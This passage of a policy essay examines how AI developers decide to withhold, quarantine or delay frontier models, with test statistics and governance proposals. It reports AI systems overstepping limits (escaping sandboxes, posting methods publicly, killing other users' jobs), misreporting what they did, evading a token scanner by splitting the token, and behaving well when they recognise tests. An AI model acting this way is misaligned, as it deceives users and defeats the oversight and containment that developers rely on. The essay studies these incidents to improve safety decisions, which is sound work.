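The state's 2025 law on frontier AI narrows this gap a little. Developers can face fines for violating their own published safety frameworks, so an engineer who refuses to help violate one can probably claim protection. Her protection depends on how firm the commitments in the company's policy are. When Anthropic dropped its duty to pause, it also weakened the legal position of any employee who might have refused to work on a model the old policy would have stopped.

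The same law protects employees who report that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, even if nobody has broken a rule. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that one incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

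Anthropic's listing brought its employees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars listed companies from punishing employees who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. If Heron's developer told investors that its filter worked when its tests showed it didn't, a tester could report this under the Act. If the company described the danger accurately and released Heron anyway, the Act would probably not protect her.

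These laws protect employees from retaliation, such as dismissal, but leave the launch decision with the company. They also give little protection to employees who report concerns to journalists. Company policies can fill some of the gaps. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting violations of its safety framework and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This helps because employees often know only some of the facts and may not want to accuse anyone.

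Many employees who disagree will leave. Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns and spoke at a protest outside its offices on the day of the listing. Resignation lets someone speak more freely, but the company loses a person who might have objected to the next release. Contracts can also discourage former employees from speaking out. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. The company said it had never done so, and dropped the terms after they became public.

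### Five questions to ask about a refusal

"Lawful refusal" has no settled legal meaning, and a private company normally needs no legal justification for keeping its own product off the market. It can still hold itself to a stricter standard, so that employees, customers and outsiders can tell a safety decision from an arbitrary one. For Heron, the standard has five parts:

1. **Authority.** Did a law, the company's charter or a written policy give this person or body the power to stop the release?
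2. **Prior rule.** Did the company state the ground for stopping it before anyone knew Heron's results?
3. **Reasons.** Did the decision-maker explain which danger the tests revealed and why the safeguards were not enough?
4. **Record.** Did someone write down the decision, the version of Heron it covered and the evidence at the time?
5. **Review.** Can someone who did not make the decision examine it and change it?

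Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview meets three of the conditions for a lawful refusal: the company had authority over its own model, gave its reasons and published a detailed record. The decision did not follow from a prior rule, since Anthropic said that its safety policy did not require it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could replace the directors, but neither customers nor the public had a formal way to ask for a review.

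OpenAI's committee has clear authority, but it can halt a model that meets every threshold, so it may act without a specific prior rule. OpenAI could adopt a general rule, like the FAA's ban on unsafe features, and require the committee to explain any halt within a fixed time, as the FDA must for a clinical hold.

The same questions apply when someone overrules a refusal. If the chief executive lifted the safety officer's hold on Heron, Sharma would have the company identify who made the decision and record the reasons before the release. The board could then review the decision while Heron was still on the company's own machines.

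## Setting the grounds for refusal and recording the decision

Heron's safety officer may have clear authority to stop the launch but not know whether she should. Her testers have found a danger, and the engineers have added a filter that has done well in early tests, but there have been few of them. A rule written in advance can settle such cases by stating who has to prove what.

### Who has to prove what

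A company can release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, or withhold it unless someone shows that it is safe. The two rules lead to different decisions only when the evidence is weak, as it often is for a new model.

Suppose testers send Heron 300 break-in requests and it helps with none of them. If the company's rule is to release Heron unless someone shows that it is dangerous, the launch goes ahead. If the product team must instead show that Heron helps with fewer than 1 in 10,000 such requests, the launch stops, because 300 tests are far too few to establish a rate that low.

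Under the more permissive rule, the testers need a demonstration to stop a launch, such as a break-in that gets past the filter. One may be enough, but a company is less likely to find one if it does little testing, so the rule gives companies a reason to test less. Under the stricter rule, the product team has to list the ways Heron could cause serious harm, show that safeguards deal with each, and estimate the remaining risk. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, so this rule would stop every release unless it came with a stated limit on acceptable risk.

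The FDA applies the permissive rule to first trials and the stricter one to sales. AI rules could likewise require a developer to show that a model is safe before publishing its weights or opening it to millions of people, but allow a small hosted trial on less evidence if the model has no way to harm people outside the trial.

OpenAI adopted the stricter burden for security alerts in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff who receive a warning of a likely serious security violation have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

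The company's leaders later proposed a similar burden for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December, describes a plan under which developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without its score changing. The proposal also left open who would enforce the thresholds.

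### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that they pose no unacceptable risk. Anthropic had a narrower requirement before it rewrote its policy in 2026. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 survey, quotes the company's commitment to make an "affirmative case" that it had identified the main risks from misaligned models and reduced them to acceptable levels.

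A safety case for Heron would start with one claim, for example that releasing it to the public will not significantly increase the number of attacks on hospitals. The product team would divide this into smaller claims that someone can check:

- The filter stops nearly all break-in requests.
- Staff notice an account that keeps trying and close it within an hour.
- Outsiders can't steal the weights.

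Each claim needs its own evidence, such as attack tests, a timed drill or a security audit. A reviewer can then challenge a specific part of the argument. For example, if the drill took six hours, the team has to speed up the response or show that the filter is strong enough for the delay not to matter.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation for any frontier reinforcement learning run to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

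The proposed guidelines cover training that discourages bad behaviour, containment that stops a model from escaping, and monitoring that detects escape attempts. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would review training data both by hand and with AI agents, repeatedly attack their own containment, and keep unalterable records of the agents' actions. If staff didn't acknowledge an urgent alert in time, the affected run would pause automatically.

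Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, several senior managers would review the safety case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report, lists the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Performance reviews for managers responsible for the run would also hold them accountable for the safety case. Thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power isn't limited to one level of management. That would help, but everyone with a veto would still belong to the company that wants the run to continue.

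A safety case can also miss dangers its writers didn't think of. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Thezvi similarly worries about OpenAI's reliance on lists, and doubts that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would also count attempted misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would give reviewers evidence about the model's behaviour before a safeguard fails.

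The September guidelines applied only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a wider system in which a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it is released to customers.

### Four grounds for refusal

A capability threshold is the easiest ground to state in advance, but crossing one rarely leads to refusal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and the company released it that month with stronger safeguards. The threshold determined which safeguards the model needed, and would have justified a refusal only if OpenAI had been unable to provide them.

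Thresholds also leave out dangers that developers can't yet measure well. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk gets a threshold only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI put deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards on a separate list for further research. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adds that two equally capable models may call for different decisions, for instance if attackers can already get a substitute for only one.

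If the safeguard is the problem, the company may be able to replace it without changing the model. For Heron to be refused on this ground, the testers would have to show how often people can get past its filter, and the policy would have to state what rate is too high.

Bad behaviour by the model itself is different because the user may have done nothing wrong. Suppose a hospital asks Heron to repair its payroll software, and Heron deletes patient records to free up space and then reports that it changed nothing else. A filter for malicious requests would not help, so the company would probably have to retrain Heron.

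The company may also have too little evidence to decide, because the tests were too few or too easy, or because the model recognised them as tests. OpenAI relied on this ground in August 2026, when it said its largest reinforcement learning run would wait while smaller runs helped to "establish more evidence of alignment" (quoted in Help Net Security). This was a sensible reason to wait, but OpenAI didn't state how much more evidence it needed. A company that uses this ground should name the missing test and the result that would be good enough.

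### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose Heron has the same chance, *p*, of helping with each break-in request, and the requests are independent. The chance that it helps with none of *n* requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of thumb for drug trials, known as the rule of three.

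After 300 clean runs, the testers can rule out only failure rates above 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company set a limit of 1 in 10,000, the same attacker's chance would be about 1% at that limit, but the testers would need about 30,000 clean runs to show that Heron meets the limit.

A test this strict also holds back many models that are safe enough. If Heron's true failure rate were 1 in 30,000, a third of the limit, it would have only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 runs without a failure. If the company decided beforehand to allow one failure, it would need about 47,000 runs for the same confidence, and Heron's chance of passing would rise only to 53%.

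The runs also have to be independent. Testers who write 300 requests and have a program reword each one 100 times will have 30,000 runs, but may not learn much more than they would from the original 300. If Heron always responds to the rewordings as it does to the original, the testers have effectively run 300 tests, and the upper bound is still 1%. The bound also applies only to a single test of one candidate. Repeated attempts weaken it, as they do at an ordinary release gate.

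### When the model recognises the test

The calculation assumes that Heron behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Suppose it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining 10% show how it would treat customers, so 30,000 clean runs provide as much evidence as 3,000 unrecognised ones. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If Heron recognised every test, any number of clean runs would be consistent with any failure rate in ordinary use.

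In general, if the model recognises a share *a* of the tests, the bound becomes 3/(*n*(1 − *a*)). Testers therefore need to estimate *a* as well as count failures. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines would have developers track how often models recognise tests and set levels that block further progress. Testers can look for signs of recognition in the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering, but this gives only a minimum for *a* because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

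Training can make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence. If an automated grader penalises suspicious passages in the reasoning, the model may learn to leave them out and still misbehave. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the reasoning from such graders. Testers can also use real tasks from internal deployment, which are harder for the model to tell apart from customers' work, but these tasks may include few of the rare situations that matter most.

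### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in October 2026. The model was meant to complete more complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it had shelved the release because the model had not met its safety and alignment standards (The Business Times, *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*).

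Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it acted beyond what they had authorised. According to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, it would continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

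These faults are worse in combination because a user can often undo an unauthorised action after learning about it, but this model might not have reported it. Neither fault involves a malicious user, so the refusal was based on the model's own behaviour. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had also become less lazy, and that Jain said safety and alignment involve a trade-off. A model that works harder to finish a task may be more likely to exceed its instructions, though OpenAI has not said that this was the cause.

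OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and then use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, while keeping the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The company said GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training it had paused the week before, after an agent got past its internet restrictions.

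The news reports described the two faults, the planned repair and Jain's judgement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". They left out what the bar was, the failure rates of the two models, the number of tests and who made the decision. An outsider couldn't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra had deceived users in one task in ten or one in 10,000.

It was also unclear whether OpenAI had refused this version for good or put it on hold. The September reports described the release as scrapped, and the plan to train new versions from the same base model suggests a refusal. But on 18 November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards".

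The day after the announcement, the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects experts' comments for journalists, published several reactions under the title *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI had reached it. He noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined what it means to stay within scope and authorisation. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a fault may not remove the underlying problem, so developers need evidence from beyond those tests. OpenAI would need such evidence for its planned repair.

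Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was plainly right to withhold the model, which he compared to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he added that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. He has found that testing AI agents one at a time can't always predict how they behave in a group. Even 30,000 runs of one agent without a failure would therefore not establish a failure rate for a thousand agents working together. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision a small step and argued that governments should set enforceable limits.

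### What a decision record should contain

The missing details about GPT-6.1 Astra are ones that a company should write down at the time, even if it publishes only some of them. Commey proposes a release memorandum that would state:

- how far ahead the decision looks;
- which groups it affects, and how likely each is to have the capability if the company withholds the model or releases it;
- the evidence for estimates of how well each group can turn access into harm or protection;
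- what would reopen the decision.

The proposal comes with a mathematical model of whether withholding helps attackers or defenders more, but the memorandum is useful without it. A company also needs to record the version it tested, who decided, the ground and the burden of proof. Here is how Heron's developer might fill in the first part of its record, with invented figures:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
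| Candidate | Heron 1.0 with break-in filter 4 |
| Decision | Safety officer refused general release on 15 February, under section 4 of the safety framework |
| Burden of proof | Product team must show that Heron helps with fewer than 1 in 10,000 break-in requests |
| Ground | Weak safeguard |
| Test result | Heron helped with 9 of 30,000 new requests |
| Signs of test recognition | Heron mentioned a possible test in 6,000 runs; all 9 failures came from the other 24,000 |
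| Upper bound | About 1 in 1,500, leaving out the 6,000 runs |
| Earlier attempts | Two candidates, with filters 2 and 3, failed similar tests |
| Dissent | Head of sales expects a rival to launch a similar model by May |
| Time horizon | Six months, to 15 August |
| Review | Board committee, within 30 days |

The upper bound is higher than 3/*n* because there were nine failures. The second part of the record estimates each group's chance of having a tool as good as Heron at finding flaws in hospital networks by 15 August:

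| Group | If refused | If released | Evidence for access | Likely use, and evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded attackers | 50% | 95% | Staff estimate, based on two rival models close to Heron | Attacks within weeks; based on three past incidents |
| Casual attackers | 5% | 25% | 5 of 20 untrained testers got past the filter; the 5% is a guess | Mostly failed attacks; weak evidence |
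| Hospital security teams | 10% | 60% | In a survey of 20 hospitals, 2 had a similar tool and 12 would use Heron | Repairs; in a trial, hospitals installed 4 in 10 within six months |

The estimates suggest that refusing Heron lowers well-funded attackers' chance of having such a tool by 45 percentage points and hospitals' chance by 50. The test result alone would not show this loss to hospitals. The refusal still follows from the company's rule, since Heron missed the limit by a wide margin, but the estimates give the committee a reason to consider giving hospitals access separately. They also show that the evidence about casual attackers is the weakest.

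The last part lists the events that would reopen the decision before August. Commey suggests four kinds: the publication of new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people are removing safeguards, and a failure to deliver promised protections. For Heron, the company might write:

- A developer in any country publishes the weights of a model that matches Heron on the break-in tests.
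- The cost of running such a model falls by half.
- Someone demonstrates a reliable way past filters like Heron's.
- Hospital software suppliers miss the 1 June date for repairs that they promised.

Reopening the decision wouldn't necessarily lead to release. If attackers could download an equally capable model, withholding Heron might mainly hurt hospitals. A reliable way to bypass the filter would be a reason to keep refusing. A new candidate, with a retrained model or a fifth filter, would need its own record.

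The company could publish most of this record, leaving out the requests that got past the filter because attackers could copy them. In August, the board can compare the estimates with what happened, including how many hospitals obtained a similar tool and how many flaws they repaired. Commey argues that without such records, nobody can tell a real head start for defenders from privileged access that never led to protection.

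## Keeping a new model in quarantine

While a company decides whether to release a model, it has to keep the model somewhere, and its own engineers will want to use it. Drug manufacturers have a similar problem, because they have to store each finished batch of pills in a warehouse before they know whether it is good.

### Quarantine in a drug factory

Under Part 211 of the Code of Federal Regulations, an American drug manufacturer must quarantine each finished batch until its quality control unit releases it. A laboratory first tests a sample to confirm, among other things, that the pills contain the right ingredient at the right strength. The unit also reviews the production records, and the company must investigate any discrepancy it can't explain, even if the pills passed every test. The investigation must also cover any other batches that might share the fault.

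The rules treat ingredients in much the same way. The manufacturer must mark every lot as quarantined, approved or rejected, and keep lots awaiting a decision apart from released ones so that workers don't use the wrong lot by mistake. Rejected ingredients stay under control for the same reason. Approved ones may need another test after long storage.

The quality control unit belongs to the manufacturer, but the regulations give it the authority to approve or reject every batch. Under FDA guidance on active ingredients, the unit should also be independent of production, so a production manager with an order to fill can't release the batch herself. For vaccines and other biological products, the FDA can also forbid the manufacturer to distribute a batch until the agency releases it. A batch never leaves quarantine just because time has passed, so it stays there if the laboratory is late.

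### A procedure for a trained model

Suppose Heron's developer adopts these rules for its next model, Heron 2. A factory quarantines every batch, but Heron 2's engineers save a new checkpoint every few hours and could not review each one. The company could instead quarantine a checkpoint when someone first wants to use it outside its training run. An approved model would return to quarantine if it did something dangerous or engineers changed its weights.

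Twenty named people may use Heron 2, and only to test it and build its safeguards. They may not use it to write the company's code or to help train other models. A list of permitted uses is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the company doesn't have to predict every risky use.

The weights stay on separate machines with no connection to the internet or the company's ordinary network. Testers can send requests to these machines but can't copy the weights. Because engineers can duplicate a weights file in minutes, the company keeps a list of digital fingerprints of approved weights, and its other computers run only files on that list. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, mainly to stop hackers from stealing the weights. Quarantine needs further controls, because a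 cluster that is very hard to break into can still let a model send requests out.

The safety officer sets the conditions for leaving quarantine before testing starts. Heron 2 must handle a fixed number of new break-in requests without a failure and complete a series of long coding tasks without going beyond its instructions. Staff must show that they can stop it within a minute, and must explain every unexpected action in its logs. Research and sales managers can dispute the results, but only the safety officer can approve the model for staff use. Release to customers needs a separate decision.

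The quarantine lasts at least 14 days, and the safety officer must decide by day 30. If she hasn't, Heron 2 stays in quarantine and the question goes to the board's committee, which has ten days to approve the model, reject it or extend the quarantine, with written reasons. A missed deadline doesn't count as approval, because managers could then get the model out of quarantine by denying the testers staff or computing power. The question goes to the committee because the safety officer could otherwise avoid blame by never deciding, as critics say FDA reviewers do. After a long quarantine, the testers should repeat some of their tests, because attackers find new methods even though the model's weights don't change.

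### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Anthropic used to give its staff access to a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Claude Mythos Preview improved so much in training that in February 2026 the company limited the first deployable version to a small group for 24 hours. During that time, Anthropic also kept the model out of tools such as Claude Code, in which a model edits files and runs commands by itself.

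Anthropic's system card describes about a dozen checks that ran in parallel. Staff replayed a week of real internal coding requests, looked for signs that the model was hiding dangerous abilities, and pressed it to steal its own weights, but it declined. They also repeated the behavioural tests while suppressing the model's awareness that it might be in a test. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation and lifted the block, and wide internal use began on 24 February.

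Staff did learn from the review what to watch for. The model was better than its predecessor at carrying out hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had not. But the worst behaviour appeared only later, when Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. In one, a simulated user told the model to escape from a secured test computer and contact a researcher. It did so, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on obscure public websites. In another, a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation job, and it shut down similar jobs belonging to every other user.

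Anthropic gives several reasons for missing this. Its automated tests struggle to imitate very long sessions, restricting access reduced the variety of tasks, and the one-day limit led testers to focus on the most blatant faults. Testers would have missed the rarest behaviour anyway. Early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300,000 interactions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case at that rate.

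The research leaders who lifted the block also had their own reasons to want the model in use. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models and to practise it on earlier versions. In the delayed internal deployment it announced in November, staff could still make limited use of the model while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

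### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI stopped internal use of a model after staff had begun working with it. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes what went wrong.

In one evaluation, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's public instructions said to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and submitted its method to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it to set new records.

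In another case, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. Many safety controls check one action at a time, and each of these steps could look acceptable by itself.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. Staff then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

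This was a sensible exit test, but an easy one, because OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to incidents like those in the replay. OpenAI published no catch rate. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which did no damage because it timed out. A reviewer deciding whether to end a quarantine should judge such a command by what it would have done if it had finished.

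### Testing is a form of use

Heron 2's testers must run the model itself, whereas a drug factory can test a few pills and leave the rest sealed. To find out whether the model can break into a network, they must have it try. A test may also differ little from ordinary work. In OpenAI's benchmark, an evaluation of the model's research ability produced a research result that people outside the company used.

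In 2026, models from several developers reached real outside systems during tests, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts. A company therefore shouldn't assume that a test computer is isolated just because somebody set it up to be. Before each dangerous test, staff should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment, and cancel the test if they succeed. The targets should be copies of real systems, with passwords that open nothing else. Somebody should also watch the test as it runs and have a way to disconnect the model that the model can't reach.

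The computer that a model controls during a test should also be separate from the one that stores its weights. Anthropic had separated the two before Mythos Preview's escape, and the model showed no ability to reach its own weights.

However, strict separation makes tests less realistic. Heron 2 may easily recognise a fake hospital network with no internet connection as a test. The testers could start with isolated systems and allow limited outside connections only after the model passes. They would test the most realistic situations last, but a model that failed early would have had fewer chances to cause harm.

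### The 14-day wait and Amodei's proposed law

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower restriction as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Mathur reports that work on safety, alignment and security is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. Because the rule covers only capabilities research, a model could be in wide use inside the company throughout the 14 days.

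Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait longer. He is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which help build still better ones. AI companies have used models for small parts of this work for years, and he doesn't object to that. But models may soon be able to build their successors with no human intervention or understanding, and he thinks it would be dangerous to let them.

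Because there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of work, a law has to draw a line somewhere. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal for a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and a qualified agency could extend the period substantially. The wait would also give safety researchers a head start with each new model.

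Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development. According to The Straits Times, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside and found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Tech Trenches reports that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

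A wait would slow this process by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose Heron 2 makes its developer's research 25% faster than Heron did. During a 60-day wait, researchers using Heron would do work that would take 48 days with Heron 2, so they would lose 12 days.

Forecasts of the total delay are also modest. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects a 60-to-90-day wait to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Both analyses use models from the same group, the AI Futures Project, so their rough agreement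 adds little confidence. Lifland also stresses that his figures are very uncertain.

Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The wait alone would add much less time than that on any of these estimates, so its value depends heavily on what people learn during it.

### What testers can learn in 1, 14 or 90 days

Suppose Heron 2's testers can run and review 1,000 independent sessions a day, and find no serious fault. Once all staff have access, they will run 100,000 sessions a day. The table uses the rule of three to show what the testers could then say about Heron 2:

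| Length of quarantine | Clean sessions | Upper bound on fault rate | Faults a day at that rate, once staff have access | Successive rounds of week-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 300 | 0 |
| 14 days | 14,000 | 1 in 4,700 | 21 | 2 |
| 90 days | 90,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 3 | 12 |

Even a 90-day quarantine would produce far fewer than the 300,000 interactions needed to catch the rarest behaviour of the early Mythos Preview. The developer could reach that number sooner with more computers and reviewers. But these wouldn't shorten a week-long task to a day, and testers would still have to run rounds one after another if they wanted to use what they learned in one to design the next.

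A longer wait also gives outsiders time to repeat the most important tests and engineers time to repair a fault. After a repair, at least some of the tests have to start again. If the wait were only 14 days, a fault found on day 12 would leave almost no time for repair and retesting, and managers would be tempted to call the fault minor.

A developer could also leave its model untouched for 90 days and learn nothing. A law that only set a minimum wait would allow this, so the wait should end only once the developer has also met stated exit conditions. Without them, a 90-day wait could reveal less than two weeks of well-staffed testing. Amodei does pair the wait with mandatory risk assessments and outside testing.

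### Can anyone police the exemption?

Work that makes a model safer often makes it more capable. When OpenAI trained its long-running model to remember instructions, the model followed them for longer. A model that remembers what it is doing after several days is also better at research. Under Anthropic's rule, managers could reasonably disagree about whether that training is safety work or capability research.

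Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws this line itself. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge it, but Tech Trenches notes that the essay doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of the jobs that used the model.

Anthropic could fix much of this. If the weights stay on restricted machines, every job has to run there, so staff could state each job's purpose beforehand and an outside evaluator could inspect a random sample. If 5% of the jobs broke the rule, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 in 1,000 did, the chance would be about 6%, even though a single job might produce a valuable idea.

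The evaluator would also need to see what each job did. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators that Anthropic has given "employee-like access". thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers' evaluators have received less access than this phrase implies, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. To tell safety work from capability research, an evaluator would need details of how a company trains its models, which are among its most valuable secrets.

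A quarantine can restrict the jobs a new model runs more easily than the ideas people get from using it. An engineer might use the model for a permitted safety experiment on day five, notice a better way to train models, and apply it that afternoon with an older model. A rule could forbid her to reuse the new model's code or data, but she would still remember what she had seen.

The law would also have to define when the wait begins. Anthropic's staff used an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, and the company kept adjusting the model's training afterwards. If the wait began only when training ended, a developer could use early versions in its research for weeks beforehand. It might also avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps, none of which counted as "significantly greater capabilities". Lifland's estimates assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement,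 which he calls generous.

### What a developer gains by ignoring the wait

With the figures for Heron 2, a developer that secretly ignored a 60-day wait would gain 12 days on an honest rival with each generation, or 72 days over six generations, which could matter. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Cheating would also be hard to detect from outside, since the developer wouldn't have to sell or announce anything.

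If a 12-day lead is worth $100 million and inspectors catch one violation in ten, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion to make cheating unprofitable. Fines like California's, at up to $1 million each, would be far too small. An agency could instead block the release of any model built with forbidden help, though it would first have to prove where the help came from.

Developers in other countries could openly ignore an American law. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. It concludes that limits on inputs and on methods such as using AI to automate research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

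Anthropic has not adopted the 60-to-90-day wait unilaterally. Häggström thinks this is indefensible, because a company that believes its work might end in catastrophe should delay it whatever its rivals do. He calculates that 14-day waits over six generations of models would add up to a delay of at most 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait. Lifland also wants longer waits, but welcomes the trial partly as practice. Lawmakers would learn most from the trial if Anthropic recorded every job whose purpose its staff disputed, and who settled the dispute.

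## Releasing a model with fewer capabilities

After weeks in quarantine, Heron 2 may prove safe for nearly everything customers want but dangerous for a few uses, such as breaking into hospital networks. Its developer can try to sell the model without those uses. It can change the weights to remove the dangerous ability, or leave them alone and control which requests reach the model. The choice matters most if someone else obtains the weights, because controls outside the model stay on the developer's computers.

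### Changing the model itself

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the data for several 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtering did not harm the models' unrelated abilities, and the models substantially resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material, for up to 10,000 training steps.

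Filtering training data holds up better than the other methods after the weights are published, but the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in a prompt, as a web search might. The models were also small by current standards. Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because a developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses but not the ordinary programming skill that Heron 2 uses to break into networks.

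Unlearning is cheaper because it doesn't require a new pretraining run. The developer trains a finished model to do badly on one subject while doing as well as before on others. Often the knowledge is only suppressed and remains in the weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) reports that leading unlearning methods were undone within 16 steps of further training. Unlearning may hinder someone who can only prompt the model, but it gives little protection once the weights are public.

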